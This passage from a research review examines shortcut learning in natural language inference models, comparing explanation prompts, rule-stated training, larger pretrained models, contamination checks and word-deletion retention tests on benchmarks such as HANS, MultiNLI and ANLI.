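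Zhang and Pavlick also selected synthetic pairs so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on these pairs pushed accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore strengthen a shortcut if it is biased enough. They tested only one shortcut and one round of generation, so their result doesn't rule out a gradual build-up over many rounds.

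### Explanations in the prompt

Developers who use a large language model without fine-tuning it can change only the prompt. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight labelled examples. The first gives only the labels. The second adds an explanation of each correct label, and the model has to explain its own answer in the same way. The third gives an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones, and the model has to explain every label too before choosing the one with the best support.

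GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The examples came from SNLI, or from ANLI's first-round training data for the ANLI tests. Here are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Explanations | SNLI | HANS | Stress tests | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 91.0 | 88.1 | 78.3 | 70.7 | 61.6 |
| | Correct label | 90.0 | 86.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 65.1 |
| | Every label | 90.3 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
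| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 87.2 | 73.1 | 80.5 | 69.2 | 59.5 |
| | Correct label | 84.7 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| | Every label | 84.0 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| Phi-4 | None | 85.5 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 61.3 |
| | Correct label | 90.0 | 84.1 | 78.2 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| | Every label | 80.5 | 84.5 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 63.4 |

The prompts don't mention any particular cue, and the same method improved scores on tests with different designs, so the gains are less likely to come from tailoring the prompt to one test. But the gains vary in size. On HANS, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 12 points, while GPT-4o improved by less than one, which is well within the variation between different sets of examples. Explaining every label also lowered Phi-4's SNLI score by five points.

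Much of the benefit of explanations seems to come simply from getting the model to reason. When Honda and Oka gave GPT-4o ordinary examples and told it to think step by step, it scored 74.9% and 66.0% on ANLI rounds 1 and 3, about the same as when the examples explained the correct labels. Explaining the incorrect labels as well raised the scores by about two points.

The extra reasoning sometimes causes errors. In one case, GPT-4o concluded that a film wasn't in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film. Honda and Oka consider this inference reasonable, but it contradicted the official label. In other cases, the model used facts that weren't in the premise. Some of the loss on SNLI may come from such disagreements over what counts as evidence.

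### Stating the intended rule during training

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, use written guidance to choose between rules that fit the training data equally well. In their simplest task, a model sees examples such as f(13, 17) = 15, all of which fit two rules: add 2 to the first number, or subtract 2 from the second. Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of test questions where the two rules give different answers. When training included the statement that the answer depends on the first number, that share rose to 96.3%, even though the test questions did not include the statement.

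For each training example, the method, published in September 2026, computes the loss three times. L₀ is the loss on the plain example, L₊ the loss after a statement of the intended rule, and L₋ the loss after a statement of a misleading one. Training minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where λ and γ are positive weights, with γ set to 0.1. The model therefore learns to give the correct answer without guidance or after good guidance, and to be less sure of it after bad guidance. It isn't obvious why the last part should help, since the bad rule also gives the correct answer on most training examples. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the effect persists when the statements are absent.

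They tried the method on entailment with only 1,000 training pairs from MultiNLI. Neutral and contradiction counted as one label:

| Model | Training | MultiNLI, matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| | Good rule added to each example | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| | Full method | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
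| | Good rule added to each example | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| | Full method | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

The two models gain 8.3 and 5.2 points on non-entailed pairs and lose almost nothing elsewhere, but both still get about half of the non-entailed pairs wrong. The statements were also written specifically for HANS, and the good rule is a warning against all three of McCoy and colleagues' faulty rules.

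The only other entailment test was MultiNLI's mismatched set, where Llama's score fell by 0.2 points and Qwen's rose by 1.4. The method replaces the cue model in a product of experts with a few sentences of English. These are much easier to write than a cue model is to build, but someone still has to know which cues to warn against.

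## Larger pretrained models and unknown training data

Researchers still test many remedies on BERT, which dates from 2018. Later models learn more from pretraining, so some of BERT's failures may have disappeared without these remedies.

### Which failures larger models removed

For *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairings of a training set with a test set. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets. A pairing counted as no longer difficult if at least one model scored over 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the paired test set.

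Fourteen pairings met this standard. At least half involve judging whether a review is positive or negative, but one involves training on MultiNLI and testing on SNLI. The largest T5 model, trained on MultiNLI, scored 91.5% on MultiNLI and 90.2% on SNLI. When trained on SNLI, it scored 92.1% on SNLI, about 2 points higher. The same gap was 10.0 points for BERT and 21.6 for ESIM.

For the challenge sets, Gupta and colleagues took the models that scored at least 85% in-distribution and reported the best result on each test. Here are some of those results next to those of earlier models:

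| Test | Earlier model | Earlier score | Best score in Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues' single-word test | ESIM | 65.6 | 97.9 |
| Hard part of SNLI | ESIM | 71.3 | 85.5 |
| Hard part of MultiNLI | ESIM | 59.3 | 88.4 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | BERT | 62 | 98.9 |
| HANS, subsequence | BERT | about 52 | 70.3 |
| HANS, constituent | BERT | about 56 | 71.2 |
| ANLI, round 1 | RoBERTa | 47.6 | 66.0 |
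| ANLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 22.1 | 49.6 |
| SQuAD with one misleading sentence (F1) | Average of 16 | 46.6 | 85.0 |

The best scores slightly overstate the performance a developer could expect, because each comes from whichever model did best on that test. A developer who chose a model by its in-distribution score would often do worse.

Gupta and colleagues also give 98.9% as the best score on the whole of HANS, which can't be right. The three parts of HANS are the same size, so no model can score higher on the whole than the average of the best scores on the parts, which is 80.1%. The 98.9% is the same as the best score for lexical overlap, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row. They also list HANS among the tests that remain difficult.

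A fine-tuned model can now distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", but it still often labels "The actor danced" as entailed by "The doctor near the actor danced". Size isn't the main reason for the improvement on lexical overlap. DeBERTa-v3-Base scored 98.5% after training on MultiNLI, with 184 million parameters compared with 11 billion for the largest T5.

None of the reading comprehension pairings met the standard, but some of those gaps are weak evidence of poor transfer. A 13-billion-parameter OPT model trained on SQuAD scored 91.3 F1 on SQuAD and 66.5 on NewsQA, but people score only about 69 on NewsQA, so the model had little room to do better. Natural Questions is a clearer case of poor transfer. The 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model trained on SQuAD scored 91.8 on SQuAD and 65.6 on Natural Questions. When trained on Natural Questions instead, it scored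 80.4 on that test. About 15 points of the 26-point gap therefore come from training on different data, and the other 11 from a harder test.

Some of the scores in this study look like errors. T5-Large trained on NewsQA reportedly scored 21.8 on NewsQA and 87.9 on SQuAD. A model that had failed to learn from NewsQA would be unlikely to do so well on SQuAD, so the problem is more likely in how the researchers scored its NewsQA answers.

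### Small edits and automatic attacks

A contrast set consists of a test example and slightly edited versions of it, usually with different answers. A model passes only if it gets all of them right. Gupta and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on contrast sets. Its instruction data already included the training sets of nearly all the datasets the contrast sets were built from. On DROP and on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, it beat the models of 2020 on the original examples but didn't show a comparable improvement in the share of contrast sets it passed. Asking it to reason step by step didn't raise that share on any dataset.

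Other apparent failures were partly due to flaws in the test. TextFooler is a program that replaces important words with similar ones until a model changes its answer. By the usual measure, its success rate against the largest GPT-2 model was 94.9% on the MultiNLI pairs that the model had labelled correctly. When Gupta and colleagues counted only attacks that left the correct label unchanged and that a separate classifier failed to detect, the rate fell to 6%.

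Part of that drop comes from the detector, which had trained on TextFooler's output. Many of the altered pairs were also bad test items. One of the researchers read a sample of TextFooler's MultiNLI pairs and found that 35% were incomprehensible or had no clear label.

### Scores of prompted models

Newer language models can do entailment without fine-tuning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them, four with public weights and four that companies run as a service. All except Grok 4.7 had to answer directly, with no reasoning first. These are their accuracies, with fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison:

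| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |

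RoBERTa's ANLI score comes from a larger version that had trained on ANLI. Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7 beat it by about 20 points.

The MultiNLI column is a poor guide to the models' relative ability. GPT-4o scores 81.5% here, but Min and colleagues got 91% from it on the same development set, also without examples in the prompt. The difference must come from the prompt wording, the method of reading off the answer or the model version. Grok's score of 71.8% probably doesn't mean that MultiNLI is harder for it than ANLI. A model that reasons at length may apply a stricter standard of entailment than MultiNLI's crowdworkers did and so score lower, much as explanations lowered some models' scores on SNLI.

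Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, compared with 52% for their fine-tuned BERT. They then added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, showing who did what to whom. GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MultiNLI. They found that the graphs made small differences between sentences stand out, so the model answered "not entailed" more often. A model can therefore get a higher overall score on HANS by answering "entailment" less often.

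### What "out-of-distribution" means when nobody knows the training data

We can easily show that HANS is out-of-distribution for BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, because the fine-tuning data is known and contains no pairs made from HANS's templates. A large language model's pretraining data, however, may contain text from thousands of sources, including the test itself. Because the training distribution P_train is unknown, nobody can check whether it differs from the test distribution P_test. Nobody can calculate the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores either, because there is no in-distribution score to subtract from.

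A model can have been exposed to a test in several ways, with different consequences:

- It may have read the source text, such as the Wikipedia passage behind an ANLI pair. This makes the passage familiar but doesn't reveal the label.
- It may have read the test pair together with its label, and could then recall the answer.
- It may have read other pairs from the same dataset. It can't recall the answer to a test pair, but it can learn the dataset's cues.

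The third kind is easy to overlook, because removing every test example from the training data wouldn't prevent it. To reduce this risk, Gupta and colleagues chose Mistral-7B for their experiments with prompted models. According to its release information, the model's instruction data left out the large collections that contain the standard training sets.

### Testing models on sentences with words removed

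Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wanted to know whether language models do well on familiar tests because they remember the test pairs or because they use cues. They damaged the sentences in 19 ways, such as deleting all the nouns, shuffling the words or removing the premise, and measured how much the scores fell.

Suppose the premise is "The hotel has a pool and a large garden" and the hypothesis is "The hotel has no pool". Without nouns, these become "The has a and a large" and "The has no". A model might still answer "contradiction" because it recognises a pair it has read from the remaining words, or because it has learned that "no" goes with contradiction. If only the nouns and verbs remain, the hypothesis becomes "hotel has pool". The cue is gone, but a model that remembers the pair might still recognise it. Removing different kinds of words can therefore help distinguish memory from reliance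 on cues.

Accuracy is awkward to compare across tests with different starting scores, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the original sentences, s_pert is accuracy on the damaged ones, and c is chance accuracy. R is 100 if the damage doesn't lower accuracy and 0 if accuracy falls to chance.

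RoBERTa scores 87.8% on MultiNLI, 54.5 points above the chance level of 33.3%. Without nouns, it keeps 72% of that margin (R = 72), or about 39 points, so its accuracy falls to about 72.5%. On ANLI it scores 56.1%, only 22.8 points above chance. Without nouns, it keeps 24% of that margin (R = 24), or about 5.5 points, so its accuracy falls to about 39%.

RoBERTa's accuracy falls by about 15 points on MultiNLI and 17 on ANLI, so much of the large difference between its two values of R comes from its lower starting accuracy on ANLI. This doesn't fully explain the difference for stronger models, because Qwen3.8-27B loses 20 points on MultiNLI and 33 on ANLI's first round.

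Damaged sentences also push language models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of MultiNLI pairs when the nouns were removed, compared with 52% when the sentences were intact. A model that still ranks the pairs sensibly can score badly just because it favours "neutral" on every pair. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all the pairs from its score on each pair, then picked the highest. This raised DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI from 22 to 49. They couldn't make the correction for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which don't return scores for their answers.

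All seven language models that answer directly kept more of their accuracy on MultiNLI than on ANLI when the nouns were removed. R ranged from 36 to 70 on MultiNLI and from 14 to 29 on ANLI. Model size made little difference to R. OLMo 3 32B is 10 points more accurate than the 7B version on intact ANLI pairs, but their R values on MultiNLI are 70 and 68.

### Looking for the tests in the training data

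MultiNLI has been on the web since 2017, so an obvious explanation for its higher retention is that the models memorized its examples during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this contamination in three ways.

In the first experiment, Qwen3.8-27B had to supply one hidden word in each item. On tests with two sentences per item, it found the exact word 43% to 70% of the time. This is not strong evidence that it had seen the tests in training, because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and it was about the same for ANLI as for MultiNLI.

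The second check measures the probabilities a model assigns to the least probable words in an item. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model may have been trained on the text. OLMo 3 32B assigned these words the highest probabilities in the first two rounds of ANLI, but Qwen showed no such pattern.

OLMo's pretraining data is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search for the text itself in their third check. They used the data for OLMo 2, because a searchable index for OLMo 3 didn't exist yet, and looked for matching sequences of 13 words. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of MultiNLI's. They found between 1% and 4% of the hypotheses that were long enough to search for. The data therefore contained many of ANLI's Wikipedia passages but few of the sentences that crowdworkers wrote about them.

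ANLI has the more familiar text but the lower retention, the opposite of what the recall explanation predicts. Within each test, retention wasn't higher for pairs with familiar premises either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 80 comparisons between pairs whose premises they had found and pairs whose premises they hadn't. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven comparisons, with differences in both directions. About four would be expected by chance alone.

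These checks can't rule out that the models recalled labelled test pairs. They found too few hypotheses to compare, and an exact search misses copies with different formatting. For models other than OLMo, the checks also relied on OLMo's data as a guess at what the model was trained on.

### Whether the surviving accuracy comes from cues

To test the other explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on MultiNLI's hypotheses. Following Gururangan and colleagues, they called the development pairs it labelled correctly (54.3%) easy and the rest hard.

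When the nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. When the words were shuffled, it lost 10.2 points less on the easy pairs. But when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed words such as "not" and "never", it lost more on the easy pairs. This reversal is the strongest part of the evidence, because if the easy pairs were simply easier in general, the model should lose less on them whichever words were removed or reordered.

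OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B behaved the same way, but the other five did so only for some kinds of damage or not at all. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs when the nouns were removed. The evidence for cues on MultiNLI itself therefore comes from three of the eight models.

### Pairs that no model could have read

The most direct evidence comes from 368 new items by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who took most of the premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and excluded any that shared 13 consecutive words with OLMo's data. Two language models that weren't being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, then wrote hypotheses in two styles. For one, they followed MultiNLI's instructions and were given some of its training pairs. For the other, they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

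Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept those on which everyone agreed with it. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without its cues, as well as 52 pairs made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Here are the values of R:

| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | New MultiNLI style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MultiNLI style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
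|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models show higher retention on new pairs in the style of MultiNLI than on MultiNLI itself. If memorisation were raising the MultiNLI scores, retention would be lower on the new pairs. With nouns removed, every model also shows higher retention on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs remain, retention is higher on the cue-free pairs for all seven models tested, which do not include Grok 4.7. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models do so well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because of shortcuts,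 not memorisation.

With about 150 pairs per style, the difference between two values of R in the table has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so DeepSeek's 4-point lead on MultiNLI-style pairs could easily be chance. Agreement between the eight models is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because they all saw the same pairs. But if the MultiNLI-style pairs had just happened to be easier, they should have stayed easier when only nouns and verbs were left.

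The new pairs don't match MultiNLI exactly. The hypothesis-only classifier scores 65.5% on the new pairs written in MultiNLI's style and 54.3% on MultiNLI, so the language models seem to have exaggerated the cues they were shown. Stronger cues would raise retention on the new pairs and could hide a small contribution from recall on the old ones. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which may affect retention under each kind of damage. Most pairs had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English.

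The experiment also doesn't show where the models learned the cues. They might have learned to link "no" with contradiction from ordinary English, or from MultiNLI training pairs included in their own training data. In the second case, they would have been exposed to the dataset but wouldn't be recalling test examples.

Grok 4.7 is the only system that reasons before answering, and it departs from the pattern on the older tests, keeping 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MultiNLI, but Mistral Large 3 keeps 36% and 23% on the two tests, so the contrast is less sharp than they describe. Grok's results come from 400 items per task, and we can't tell from one model whether reasoning in general makes the difference.

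### When a model already knows the answer

A model can also keep performing well when a passage is damaged because it doesn't rely on the passage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of the models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, whose evidence comes from biomedical abstracts. They measured how well each model ranked questions whose answer was "yes" above those whose answer was "no". Without any evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance.

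The wording of the questions doesn't seem to reveal the answers. A classifier given only the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% for always giving the more common answer. The models had most likely learned the biology in training. When a model has broad knowledge, a correct answer on a reading comprehension test doesn't show that the model used the passage. Such knowledge is useful in practice, but it can lead to wrong answers if the passage is right and what the model learned is out of date.

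### Sentence structure as a cue

The same kind of learning can happen outside these benchmarks. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models link a subject area with the grammatical pattern of its sentences. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, with each type of fact written in its own pattern of parts of speech. For example, facts about countries might all follow the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

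The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the pattern from training, but only 40% to 51% with a pattern that belonged to another subject. Replacing important words with their opposites while keeping the right pattern left accuracy at 90% or higher. With the wrong pattern, the largest model did no better than the smallest.

This shows that a model with extensive pretraining can still come to depend on sentence structure after fine-tuning, but not that the dependence was a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording vague, so that "association" could refer to any relation. The sentence's pattern was then the main clue to whether the answer should be a country, a genre or an occupation, so it was reasonable for the model to use it.

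They also tested existing models on three tasks from a public instruction-tuning collection, including a version of SNLI with explanations. They took instructions with which a model had answered an example correctly and instructions with which it had failed, and reworded both with synonyms. On the SNLI task, OLMo 2 7B scored 61% with rewordings of the successful instructions and 46% with rewordings of the failed ones. GPT-4o scored 44% and 21%.

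This procedure almost guarantees some drop, because a rewording of an instruction that failed will often fail too. GPT-4o's scores are also strange, since it got 89% when the instructions contained random words, twice its score when the instructions kept their meaning. It also scores about 90% on SNLI with ordinary prompts, so the low scores may reflect the form of its answers more than its grasp of entailment. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on the collection. They didn't test any reasoning models.

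### Are the old tests obsolete?

Several of these test sets are no longer useful for ranking strong models. Glockner and colleagues' test is nearly solved, a good model loses only about 2 points when moving from MultiNLI to SNLI, and most models lose even less from ordinary edits to SQuAD's passages. The remaining errors on MultiNLI include many pairs on which people disagree. The language models got 93% to 98% of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free pairs right when the sentences were intact, so they can evidently draw simple inferences without the familiar cues.

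The evidence that the weakness persists is strongest for fine-tuned models. The best of them still get about 30% of the examples wrong in two parts of HANS, and in Shaib and colleagues' experiment, a 13-billion-parameter model learned a new cue from about 20,000 examples. Better pretraining gives a model other ways to reach the right answer, but fine-tuning still reinforces any feature that predicts the label.

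The evidence is weaker for prompted models. Deleting the nouns shows what a model can do with a cue when little else is left, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the cue when given the whole sentence. A person shown "The has no" might well guess "contradiction" too. A better test would use new, complete sentences and compare a model's accuracy when the cue points to the wrong label, as in entailed hypotheses that contain "no", with its accuracy on equally difficult sentences where the cue points to the right one.

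Such a test would also have to stay private. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis told their volunteers not to paste the new pairs anywhere online, but they plan to release the pairs on publication. After that, nobody can assume that a new model wasn't trained on them.
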